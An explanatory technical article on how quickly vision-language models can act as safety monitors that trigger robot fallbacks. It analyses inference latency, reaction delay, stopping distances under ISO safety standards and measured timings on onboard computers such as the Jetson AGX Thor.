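# How fast and how dependably can a vision-language model monitor a robot? Onboard compute, inference delay and network loss

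## What is a foundation-model monitor, and where does its delay come from?

A foundation-model monitor is a large pretrained AI model that watches a robot and raises an alarm when something is wrong. It does not steer the robot. After an alarm, the robot switches to a fallback, a safe behaviour that its engineers prepared in advance, such as stopping, landing or holding position. A foundation model is a neural network that learned from broad data, mostly text and images from the internet, and can do many tasks without retraining. For robots with cameras, the most important kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text.

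The monitor often watches another neural network. Agia's Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes a learned policy as a deep network that learns to turn rich sensor readings into control targets by imitating demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one such policy, built on a VLM but outputting robot movements instead of text. These policies can be very dexterous, but they can also go wrong when conditions differ from their training data. Agia treats monitoring during operation as one way to catch this before the task fails.

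### Hazards that depend on meaning

Ordinary obstacle detection measures whether something is ahead, how far away it is and how fast it moves, but some scenes are dangerous for other reasons. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) flew a four-rotor drone that had to land on a red box in a cluttered room. In one scenario, another drone was already on the box. An engineer who anticipated this case could train a detector for occupied landing pads, but the next pad might be icy or covered in burning debris, and nobody can list every such case in advance. An unfamiliar object also doesn't always justify an alarm. A keyboard on the floor was just as new to the drone as the other drone on the box, but the right response was to land as planned.

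In the other standard example, from *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), a Tesla drove behind a truck carrying out-of-service traffic lights. The car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, although the object detector had identified the objects correctly. Elhafsi and colleagues call such a scene a semantic anomaly, meaning an unusual combination of individually familiar things. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) define a scene as anomalous if at least one pair of objects stands in a relation that the expected context does not allow. In the Tesla example, that relation is "carried on", between the traffic lights and the truck.

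This explains why older anomaly detectors tend to miss these cases. They measure the perception network's uncertainty or how unfamiliar the image looks, but here the network correctly identifies familiar objects with high confidence. The language-model monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built could barely detect plain recognition errors, which an uncertainty-based detector can catch, so it supplements such detectors rather than replacing them.

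### From a warning to a fallback

The idea of asking a language model comes from that 2023 work. Elhafsi and colleagues took an image from a simulated car's camera twice a second. An object detector that accepts free-text labels listed what was in view and where it was (for instance, "near the road"). A template added instructions to this list, and a text-only language model reasoned in writing about whether anything in the scene could confuse the car. The weak point was the translation into text, because the detector sometimes mistook a real stop sign for a picture of one on a billboard and the language model had no image to check. Brusnicki and colleagues therefore give the image itself to a VLM. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Foundation models on the bridge*, and they tested their system on a real vessel in a harbour. Their examples of objects whose meaning matters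 at sea include a diver-down flag, which signals to other boats that there are people in the water.

In the 2023 experiments the verdict was only a warning, but Sinha and colleagues connected it to the controls. Their language model either lets the robot continue or selects one of several numbered fallbacks, which for the drone were landing on a second box and hovering in a holding zone. Because a large model is too slow to consult at every moment, a small, fast detector compares each observation with stored records of normal operation and triggers the large model only when the match is poor. On the vessel of Christensen and colleagues, the VLM chooses either to hold position or to make one short manoeuvre from a set that other software has already confined to open water. A human operator can take over by joystick at any time. In both designs the model chooses between prepared behaviours,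 and conventional control software carries them out.

### How a VLM produces its answer

Inference latency is the time from giving a model its input to receiving its complete answer. For a VLM, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models*, write it as a sum:

latency = image encoding + prefill + (number of output tokens × time per output token)

Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes, roughly words or pieces of words. The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and converts each into a list of numbers, and a further layer turns these into tokens that the language model can read alongside the prompt. The number of tokens per image depends on the model's design. Some of the models profiled in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) always produce 265, whatever the resolution,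 while others range from 73 for a small image to more than 1,000 for a large one.

The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole input, image and prompt together, in one parallel pass and keeps the intermediate results in memory. In the decode stage that follows, it generates its output one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so these steps cannot run in parallel. For each token, the processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast decoding runs, and much of the computing power sits idle.

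An output token therefore takes far longer to generate than an input token takes to read. Zhan and colleagues put the ratio at between 11 and 39, depending on the model. They also gave one small VLM the same images with two different prompts. It produced about 3 tokens when asked to name the main object in one word, counting the marker that ends the answer, and about 400 when asked to describe the image. At that model's ratio of 11, generating the description takes as long as reading about 4,400 input tokens, while the one-word answer takes as long as reading about 33. The image itself takes up only 265 input tokens. The one-word answer eliminates nearly all of the decode time, but encoding, prefill and some fixed overhead remain.

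A monitor that replies with a single word is faster, but written reasoning often improves the verdict. Sinha and colleagues generally got better judgements from chain-of-thought answers, in which the model first assesses each element of the scene in writing, than from single-token answers. Brusnicki and colleagues query the VLM five times per image, four times to describe different aspects of the scene and once to judge it. They concede that this limits real-time use, and train a smaller model to give the verdict in one step. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a diagnosis takes may cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

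### The path of one camera frame

The layers of a robot run at very different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid-robot company Figure, reports 1,000 updates a second for the network that keeps the company's robot balanced and 200 for the policy above it, which turns camera images and other sensor readings into joint targets. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) runs its layers at 500 and 50. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 7 to 9 updates a second for the VLM that guided the policy in Figure's earlier system, the original Helix. That VLM helped steer the robot and did not monitor it, but its rate shows how fast a 7-billion-parameter model can run when it outputs a block of numbers instead of text.

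| Layer | Example | Updates per second | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Helix 02 | 1,000 | 1 ms |
| Motor control | Humanoid whole-body controller | 500 | 2 ms |
| Policy | Helix 02 | 200 | 5 ms |
| Policy | Humanoid whole-body controller | 50 | 20 ms |
| VLM guiding a policy | Original Helix | 7–9 | about 110–140 ms |
| Monitor | Simulated car, 2023 | 2 | 500 ms |

The last row is the rate at which Elhafsi and colleagues sampled the camera, not the time each verdict took to arrive. Inference accounts for only part of that time.

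When a hazard comes into view, there may be a delay before the monitor receives an image of it, because the monitor judges only some of the camera's images. At two images a second, this wait can last half a second. The sampled image then has to reach the host computer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, found that this took about 50 ms on a real robot, not much less than the 62 ms their VLA needed for inference. Next, preprocessing software resizes the image and assembles the prompt. If the model runs on another machine, the image must travel there and the answer must travel back. If several robots share a server, a request may also have to wait for others to finish or for a batch to fill.

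Inference starts only at this point. If the model raises an alarm, a cautious designer may want more frames to confirm it, so that one misread image does not ground the drone, but each extra frame adds delay. The command then goes to the actuators, which take a little time to turn it into motion. In *PhyAI*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the path of a VLA's request into observation, transfer, queueing, inference and actuation. They point out that running the model onboard removes the network but not the copying of data between devices, and that faster inference does not eliminate the time needed for observation and actuation.

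### Reaction delay, frame rate and tail latency

The quantity that matters for safety is the reaction delay, the time from the moment a hazard is visible to the moment the robot begins its fallback. Let *T* be the time between sampled frames, *D* the time from capturing a frame to having its verdict, *k* the number of consecutive frames that must agree, and *A* the time from verdict to fallback. If the monitor judges every frame correctly and *D* stays constant, then

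*D* + (*k* − 1)*T* + *A* ≤ reaction delay ≤ *D* + *kT* + *A*

The lower limit applies when the hazard appears just before a sample, and the upper limit when it appears just after. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the single-frame case for VLAs. Because events are not synchronized with the robot's sampling, it treats the reaction time as equally likely to fall anywhere between the limits, so on average the reaction time exceeds the minimum by half a sampling interval.

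Many monitors would take a new frame as soon as they finish judging the last one. *T* then equals *D*, and a single-frame alarm comes between one and two latencies after the hazard appears, excluding actuation. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) reaches the same bounds for agents that play video games, and *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes the same doubling in driving. A monitor with a latency of one second may need two seconds to react, or three if it needs a second frame to confirm the hazard. This assumes that the hazard stays in view until the next sample, since the monitor misses any hazard that appears and disappears between samples.

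A monitor can have a high frame rate, meaning that it judges many images per second, and still respond slowly. If ten processors each need a full second per image and start one after another at intervals of 0.1 seconds, together they judge ten images a second. Each result is still based on an image taken a second earlier, so the reaction delay is between 1.0 and 1.1 seconds. This improves on the earlier worst case of two seconds, and confirming a result with another frame now adds only 0.1 seconds. But adding more processors cannot bring the delay below one second, because each image still takes that long to process. *Chanakya* (2021) reports the same effect for object detection, where even a simulated unlimited supply of graphics processors raised throughput but did not change latency.

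Batching can widen the gap. Wang and colleagues ran a VLA on a data-centre processor in batches of 32 requests and completed about 100 requests a second, an average of one every 10 ms, but each request had to wait about 320 ms for its full batch to finish. If a monitor falls behind its camera and works through the backlog in order, its verdicts also become increasingly out of date. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), an early argument for scoring perception systems against the state of the world when their answer arrives, notes that waiting idle for a new frame can be better than starting on one that will soon be stale.

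So far *D* has been constant, but in practice it varies with queues, the network and the length of the answer. When Zhan and colleagues asked for descriptions of images, the average length rose from 95 tokens for the simplest images to 482 for the most crowded, so a monitor that describes what it sees is likely to be slowest in busy scenes, where a robot has most to avoid. An average can hide tail latency, which is the delay of the slowest few per cent of answers. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) tested deliberate attempts to slow VLMs down and found that three models differed greatly in how often the delay became severe. Delays should be milder in ordinary operation, but a moving robot still has to be ready for a late answer. Sinha and colleagues therefore plan around an upper limit on the large model's response time. They prescribe a strict format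 to keep the length of its answers steady, and suggest a simple field test to find how slow the network usually gets. Their proof that the robot can still reach the fallback the model chooses holds only if the answer arrives within that limit.

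## How fast must a monitor be for the robot to stop in time?

Whether a given response time is short enough depends on how far the robot travels in the meantime. Suppose a hazard comes into view while the robot is moving at speed *v*. The robot keeps that speed for the whole reaction delay *τ* and covers a distance *vτ*. Then it brakes. At a constant deceleration *a* it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The distance from first sight of the hazard to standstill is therefore

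*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

This assumes that the robot does not slow down while it waits, and that its fallback is a plain stop.

A designer has to set *τ* to the upper limit of the reaction delay, which is one sampling period plus the latency, or twice the latency if the monitor judges frames one after another. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, observed this doubling on a real robot arm. Their controller flashed a light bulb in view of the camera, and they timed how long the arm took to slow down. The delays were longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had captured an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

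### From seconds to metres

Take an indoor robot that moves at 1.5 m/s, about walking pace, and brakes at 2 m/s². Braking alone takes 0.56 m. Three delays show what the monitor adds:

- **0.1 seconds** is roughly the worst case for the small, fast detector of Sinha and colleagues, which runs 20 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer made for robots. The robot stops after 0.7 m.
- **1 second** is the worst case for a VLM with a latency of half a second. The robot stops after 2.1 m.
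- **20 seconds** is the average delay in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), which used a robot with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and ran the captioning and language models on external services. The robot in the example would travel 30.6 m.

The 20-second average comes from 88 measurements that ranged from 6 to 51 seconds. At 51 seconds the example robot would travel about 77 m. In the study, slow verdicts typically arrived after the robot had finished the action being checked.

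The table extends the calculation to a drone and a car. The decelerations are round numbers assumed for firm braking. The drone's speed is the middle of the 3 to 13 m/s range over which *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) tested how well a drone could dodge a pole.

| Machine | Speed | Assumed deceleration | *τ* = 0.1 s | *τ* = 1 s | *τ* = 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor robot | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.7 m | 2.1 m | 30.6 m |
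| Drone | 8 m/s | 5 m/s² | 7.2 m | 14.4 m | 166 m |
| Car in town | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 6 m/s² | 17.5 m | 30.0 m | 294 m |

When *τ* is greater than *v*/(2*a*), the robot travels farther during the delay than while braking. With these figures, that threshold is about 1.2 seconds for the car, 0.8 for the drone and 0.4 for the indoor robot. A slow robot has more time in absolute terms, but the monitor's delay accounts for most of its stopping distance at a much shorter delay.

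In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla by issuing motion commands, and the car kept moving while they computed the next one. The fastest model, Astra, took a median of 4.9 seconds from its previous action to a new motion command, and the slowest, Fable, took 22.2 seconds. With Astra, the car travelled a median of about 4 m from when the last image the model received was captured to when its command was accepted. A monitor should be faster, because giving a one-word verdict is easier than driving, but the vehicle will still have moved by the time the verdict arrives.

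### The highest safe speed for a given monitor

Often the distance is fixed and the speed is what the designer can choose. A robot that comes round a corner may first see a hazard at a distance *L*. Setting *d* equal to *L* and solving the quadratic equation for *v* gives the highest speed at which it can still stop:

*v*max = *a* × (−*τ* + √(*τ*² + 2*L*/*a*))

For a hazard first seen at 3 m, the indoor robot's speed limit is 3.3 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 2.0 m/s with 1 second and 0.15 m/s with 20 seconds. The last limit is a tenth of the robot's normal speed.

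Better brakes help much only if the monitor is fast. Doubling the deceleration to 4 m/s² raises the first limit from 3.3 to 4.5 m/s, but the last one stays at 0.15 m/s. When the delay is long, the speed limit is close to *L*/*τ*, so braking has almost no effect on it. The robot can then go faster only if the delay is shortened or the hazard is seen from further away. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that designers of robots that work near people have to trade off floor space, braking, sensor coverage and model latency.

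The result depends heavily on *L*, which is hard to determine for a VLM. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) derives a similar speed limit for aircraft that land vertically, but it uses the distance at which the sensors are guaranteed to detect an obstacle and assumes that there is always an obstacle just beyond it. Such a guarantee is hard to give for a VLM, which may recognise ice on a landing pad in one image and miss it in the next. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) notes that in automatic braking, a model may need several more images of an approaching obstacle to recognise it, and this delay reduces the time left to react however fast the hardware is. If a hazard is visible at 10 m but the model first recognises it at 6 m, the formula has to use 6 m.

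A drone that swerves instead of stopping faces a similar limit. According to *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, its maximum speed depends on how far it can see, its frame rate, its processing time and the time it needs to tilt before it can move sideways. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to moving obstacles. It replaces the drone's own speed with the closing speed, at which the drone and obstacle approach each other, and the delay includes the time the software takes to decide to evade.

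### How safety standards convert response time into distance

Factories have dealt with the same problem for decades, usually with a person as the moving obstacle. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the method in its standard 13855, whose current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). It covers where to place safeguards such as light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats, so that a machine becomes safe before a person can reach it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula, which in words is

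separation distance = approach speed × overall response time + reaching distance + supplement

The approach speed is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a moving hand or arm. The overall response time runs from when the sensor triggers until the machine has stopped or is otherwise safe, so it includes braking. The reaching distance allows for how far a body part can get past the safeguard before the sensor reacts, and the supplement covers sources of error such as inaccurate measurements and worn brakes.

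Each extra second of delay therefore adds 1.6 m to the clear space a robot needs around it. A fixed robot arm with a monitor that took 20 seconds would need 32 m, plus more to allow for the time the arm takes to stop.

If the machine itself moves, the 2024 edition adds the distance the hazard travels towards the person. For a robot that holds a steady speed and then brakes at a constant rate, this term equals *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*), the stopping distance derived above. The person keeps walking throughout the delay and the braking time. For the indoor robot, which needs 0.75 seconds to brake, the required separation before any supplements is 2.1 m with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 4.9 m with 1 second and 64 m with 20 seconds. Each extra second of delay adds 3.1 m, because both the robot and the person are moving.

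Standards for industrial robots use the same reasoning under the name speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as a person comes closer. The formula first appeared in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, list its six terms:

- the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, at 1.6 m/s if nothing measures their speed
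- the distance the robot covers while it reacts
- the distance the robot covers while it stops
- the distance a body part can intrude before the sensor notices it
- the uncertainty in the person's position
- the uncertainty in the robot's position

Most of that specification is now part of the main robot standard, ISO 10218-2, *Robotics* (2025), which has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. The standard still cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies. It does not cover flying robots, household robots or the hazards of mounting an arm on a mobile platform, so for many robots that might carry a VLM monitor, the figures are a benchmark rather than a requirement.

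Bricher and Müller applied the formula to four neural networks that locate people in camera images, all much smaller and more specialised than a VLM. The networks' longest measured delays ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, which adds 0.49 to 1.30 m to the required separation at 1.6 m/s. The slowest network still gave the shortest average work cycle, slightly shorter than the fastest network's. It located body parts to within about 15 cm, while the two networks that only located the person as a whole were off by more than 30 cm, and position errors also add to the required separation. The trial had only one test subject and one task, but it suggests that greater precision can offset some of a model's delay.

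Measuring the response time is harder for a VLM than for a light curtain. According to Pilz, engineers measure it by taking the highest of ten readings. That is reasonable for equipment whose delay hardly varies. But if a model has a long tail of slow answers, ten independent readings have only a 40% chance of including at least one from the slowest 5%. A designer who followed this procedure could easily certify a distance that is too short for the model's slowest answers.

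### Do semantic hazards develop slowly?

By these calculations, a monitor that judges one or two images a second is too slow to prevent many collisions. Its defenders reply that it isn't meant to prevent collisions. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose a VLM that checks the road once or twice a second alongside the car's ordinary driving software and hands over to a fail-safe system when it finds an anomaly. Each verdict takes about half a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. They consider this acceptable because the model is outside the main control loop and semantic anomalies "evolve over seconds, not milliseconds".

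The paper asserts this about the hazards without measuring it. Its design can also take longer than the half-second to react. At two verdicts a second the worst-case delay is 1 second, and at one verdict a second it is 1.5. To avoid false alarms, the paper recommends waiting for several consecutive detections. Requiring three would add two sampling periods and raise the worst case to between 2 and 3.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 to 49 m before it begins to brake. In the paper's video tests, the model also judged five images at a time, taken one second apart. A hazard that appeared half a second ago is in at most one of those five, so the model may need even longer to detect it.

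A delay of 3.5 seconds is short enough for some hazards. Smoke filling a corridor and a spill spreading across a floor both take many seconds to become dangerous, and a robot can see them from a distance. The indoor robot needs 5.8 m to stop with this delay, so seeing the smoke from 10 m away leaves 4.2 m to spare. The delay is also short enough for a landing pad that is already on fire or a flag warning of divers, if the robot approaches slowly enough.

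Whether a hazard "develops over seconds" depends on the vehicle's speed as well as on the scene. Even a hazard that does not change can leave very little time. If a car at 50 km/h comes over a hill and a fallen load is 40 m ahead, the car will hit it in less than 3 seconds unless it brakes, and it must begin braking within about 1.7 seconds to stop in time.

A child who steps out from behind a parked van is a harder case. At walking speed, the child covers the first metre in about 0.6 seconds, and a monitor that samples once a second may receive no image in that time. The safety distances in ISO 13855 do not cover this case, because they apply only to people aged 14 and over and exclude running, jumping and falling. A fast obstacle detector is the right tool, because it can trigger braking without identifying the obstacle as a child. A VLM could help only by recognising an earlier sign of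 danger, such as a ball rolling into the road, and that sign may last no more than a second or two.

Falling objects leave even less time. An object takes 0.64 seconds to reach the floor from a 2-metre shelf and 0.39 seconds from a 75-centimetre table. Even with a latency of half a second, an alarm about the fall would come at about the moment of impact or after it. The monitor therefore has to detect the object while it is still too close to the edge. The hazard is slow at that stage, but recognising it also requires predicting that the object could fall.

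In these two cases a fast layer or an earlier warning can make up for the slow monitor. The division of labour has a more serious gap when a hazard develops quickly and can only be recognised by understanding the situation. Household robots often touch things on purpose, so a proximity sensor cannot tell a harmless movement from a dangerous one. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects 438 simulated or AI-generated videos of such situations, and gives putting a metal object in a microwave as an example of a dangerous mistake. It states that hazards in these changing settings typically unfold within one second, and that a monitor sampling once a second is often too late to give a useful warning.

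Their results support this only in part. Raising the sampling rate of their two-model monitor from one to five images a second increased its safety score only from 23.5 to 25.0 out of 100, and at ten images a second the score fell slightly, so too few images cannot have been the main problem. Even the best single model warned in the useful window, between the first visible sign of danger and the last chance to intervene, in only 22% of the videos. It warned too early in more than half of them.

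The benchmark is also lenient about delay. Pu and colleagues set the deadline for a warning at 200 milliseconds before the point of no return, which leaves the robot that long to respond. They measured their own monitor's latency separately, at an average of 3.1 seconds. They argue that the monitor makes up for much of this delay by warning about 2.4 seconds early. It can do so when the danger is already visible, but if a hazard takes less than a second from first sign to harm, the warning would have to come before there was anything to see.

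*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer way to score a monitor. It counts a warning as useful only if the robot has time to react and brake, with a safety margin on top. A later warning is "too late", even if it comes before the danger. With a monitor that takes 1.5 seconds in the worst case, the indoor robot would have to receive the first sign of danger at least 2.25 seconds ahead, plus the margin. The paper assumes a reaction time instead of using each model's measured latency, so slow models score better than they should.

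They ran three VLMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters on nearly 35,000 recorded images from robots moving among people and obstacles. No model recognised more than about 1% of the unsafe images in any configuration. Most of these images were unsafe because a person or object was within roughly half a metre of the robot, a distance that a laser scanner measures directly. Both facts strengthen Runwal and colleagues' case for leaving collisions to a separate fast layer. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* also says that heavy models running about once a second are of limited use against fast-moving collisions.

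It doesn't help with hazards that develop quickly and depend on what the objects are. Runwal and colleagues set a latency limit of one second and say that their monitor must not be the only safety layer, partly because it still misses too many hazards. Sinha and colleagues allow for such hazards to develop quickly. Their fast detector is meant to catch sudden changes in meaning, and the robot keeps its escape routes open until the large model answers. But the detector can only react to what looks unfamiliar, so it could miss a robot hand carrying a fork towards a microwave, which may look much like the same hand carrying a fork towards a drawer.

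## How fast do vision-language models run on a robot's own computer?

A monitor that runs on the robot doesn't need a network, but its computer must be small and battery-powered. On such hardware, latency depends mainly on how much text the model generates. A one-word verdict can take about a quarter of a second, while a few hundred tokens of reasoning can take ten seconds or more.

### Computers built for robots

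Many research robots carry a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer that combines a CPU with a graphics processor (GPU). Neural networks run mostly on the GPU. Recent studies mainly use the AGX Orin and the newer, more powerful AGX Thor. The CPU and GPU share memory, so a large model leaves less for the robot's other software. Thor has 128 GB of memory, the AGX Orin has 32 or 64 GB, and the cheaper Orin Nano has 8 GB.

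*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared Thor with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. The AMD chip has as much memory, at nearly the same speed, but less than a quarter of Thor's computing power for 16-bit numbers. Their power ranges are similar, at 40 to 130 watts for Thor and 45 to 120 for the AMD chip. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also covered chips from Intel and Huawei, with a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, for comparison.

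Memory size determines whether a model can run at all. Zhou and colleagues note that a 7-billion-parameter policy does not fit on a smaller Huawei chip with 12 GB of memory. An ordinary CPU can swap data to disk when memory runs short, but then it produces less than one answer per second. If the model fits, memory speed becomes the main concern.

### Why memory speed limits the model

To run each step of a neural network, the processor has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, but the step can't finish before the slower of the two. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, use this to calculate a minimum time for each operation:

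minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. Adding up the minimum times of all operations gives a lower limit on the whole model's running time.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a VLM with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 GB. Thor's GPU has to read all of it to generate each token, which takes at least 51 ms at 273 GB per second. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, takes only about 0.05 ms at Thor's 258 trillion operations per second. More computing power alone would therefore not generate tokens any faster. Quantization does, because it stores the weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, the model shrinks to 3.5 GB and the minimum time per token falls to 13 ms.

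At 16 bits, a 3-token verdict takes at least 0.15 seconds to generate, and a 300-token explanation takes at least 15.4 seconds. At 4 bits, these minimum times fall to 0.04 and 3.8 seconds. With the 16-bit model, the indoor robot from the previous section, which moves at 1.5 m/s, can stop within about 1 m if the monitor generates the short verdict, but needs about 47 m if it generates the long explanation. Both distances assume that the monitor processes frames one after another, and they exclude the time needed to capture, encode and read the image.

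Reading the input takes much less time per token than writing the output, because prefill fetches the weights only once for all input tokens. On Thor, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching only when the input exceeds about 945 tokens. In the ideal case, Thor could therefore read a 265-token image and a short prompt in the time it takes to write one output token. On the AMD chip the threshold is about 230 tokens, so reading the same input would take somewhat longer than writing one token.

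The table gives the minimum time per output token for the same 7-billion-parameter model on each device. The Intel and RTX cards also need a host computer.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Per token, 16-bit | Per token, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 51 ms | 13 ms |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 55 ms | 14 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 204 GB/s | 69 ms | 17 ms |
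| Huawei Ascend 310P | 48 GB | 205 GB/s | 68 ms | 17 ms |
| Intel Arc B60 Pro | 24 GB | 456 GB/s | 31 ms | 8 ms |
| RTX 4090 (desktop) | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s | 14 ms | 4 ms |

### How close real software comes to the limit

Jiang and colleagues calculated all their figures for Thor rather than measuring them. They predict 53 ms for π0, a widely used VLA with 2.7 billion parameters. To check their method, they compared its predictions for an RTX 4090 with the timings of a program that other researchers had tuned by hand for that card. The program ran at 73 to 83% of the predicted speed.

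Ordinary software is much slower than the calculated minimum. When Zhou and colleagues ran π0 on Thor, it took 246 ms, nearly five times as long. Xu and colleagues showed how much of such a gap comes from the software by running π0.5, the successor to π0, on Thor in several ways with the same input. It took 318 ms in its standard form, 128 ms after automatic compilation and 73 ms with a specialised program that merges many small GPU operations into fewer large ones. Storing the weights in fewer bits, some of them in 4, reduced this to 44 ms. A published latency therefore depends on the software as much as on the device. The specialised program supported only two of the 18 models Xu and colleagues tested, so a designer who picks a different VLM can't count on a similar gain.

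Better software gives a smaller speedup when a model writes text, because the time needed to read the model's weights from memory limits its speed. VLA-0, a policy in *VLA-HWBench*, writes its movements as decimal numbers, much as a monitor would write a sentence. It has 3.75 billion parameters and takes about 30 ms per token on Thor, close to the 27 ms needed just to read all its weights at 16 bits. Another model in the benchmark, MolmoAct2, can produce movements either by writing tokens or by refining a whole block of numbers in a few steps. Removing the overhead of starting each GPU operation made the refining version 1.9 times as fast, but the writing version only 1.13 times as fast.

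High memory bandwidth does not guarantee fast inference. VLA-0 took 17.9 seconds on the AMD chip to produce the answer that took 6.3 seconds on Thor, although the two chips' memories are almost equally fast. The AMD chip took 86 ms per token, while its hardware would allow about 29 ms.

The GPU also has to move data other than the weights. Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, applied the same formula to a policy built on a VLM with 4 billion parameters. They calculated a minimum of 340 ms per pass on Thor, although reading the weights once should take only about 30 ms. Much of the rest probably comes from moving intermediate results, because the model processes up to a minute of video frames and a map. On a desktop RTX 5090, they calculated a minimum of 108 ms and measured 225 ms.

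A monitor that has to use earlier observations will face a similar delay. Jiang and colleagues modelled a version of π0 that keeps its past observations in memory. Storing 1,000 observations of three camera images each raised the calculated latency on Thor from 53 to 768 ms.

### What timings of policies reveal about monitors

Most published timings on robot hardware are for policies rather than monitors. *VLA-HWBench* is the broadest collection, with 18 policies in 19 configurations. On Thor, their latencies ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds. The number of parameters explained only 9% of the variation, and the way a model produces its output mattered far more. The 14 configurations that generate a block of movements, either in a single pass or by refining it over a few steps, took 77 ms to 1.2 seconds. The five that write tokens one by one, including two that generate reasoning tokens before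 they act, took 1.0 to 6.3 seconds.

The fastest results therefore don't carry over to a monitor that explains itself, although the times for preprocessing, image encoding, prefill and each written token do. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with 7.7 billion parameters, is a useful stand-in for a monitor that answers in one word. It generates eight movements in a single pass through its language model, which is nearly the same work as reading an image and producing one token. This took 250 ms on Thor with standard software and 16-bit weights. If a monitor took as long, the reaction delay would be up to half a second, and the indoor robot could stop within 1.3 m. However, the benchmark used two images of only 256 by 256 pixels. Recognising ice on a distant landing pad may require higher-resolution images, which in many models means more tokens.

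Writing out its reasoning can make a model much slower. DeepThinkVLA, which has 2.9 billion parameters, took 2.4 seconds on Thor when it wrote out its reasoning and 0.14 seconds when Xu and colleagues made it skip that step. They caution that the version without reasoning needs its own test of task success. A monitor that skips reasoning would also need its own test, because Sinha and colleagues generally got better verdicts from written reasoning.

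Some other robot studies report how long their models' answers were, which makes it easier to compare them with a monitor:

- Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, timed Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose VLM that a robot can use to answer questions about its surroundings. Their figures imply about 1.7 seconds on Thor for 32 tokens.
- *ASENA* (2026) describes a navigation policy on the Thor of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. It needed 2.7 seconds to look at eight images and write 32 tokens.
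- *LocalNav* (2026) uses a VLM on an AGX Orin to guide a four-legged robot's search for objects. In 10 seconds it can write about 400 tokens.
- *LiteVLA-Edge* (2026) limits its policy to 12 tokens and reports 0.15 seconds on an AGX Orin.

| Model | Computer | Weights | Output | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepThinkVLA, reasoning skipped | Thor | 16-bit | 10 movements | 0.14 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Thor | 16-bit | 8 movements | 0.25 s |
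| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Thor | 16-bit | 32 tokens | about 1.7 s |
| DeepThinkVLA with reasoning | Thor | 16-bit | reasoning and 10 movements | 2.4 s |
| *ASENA* | Thor | 16-bit | 32 tokens | 2.7 s |
| VLA-0 | Thor | 16-bit | 208 tokens | 6.3 s |
| *LiteVLA-Edge* | AGX Orin | quantized | up to 12 tokens | 0.15 s |
| *LocalNav* | AGX Orin | 4-bit | about 400 tokens | about 10 s |

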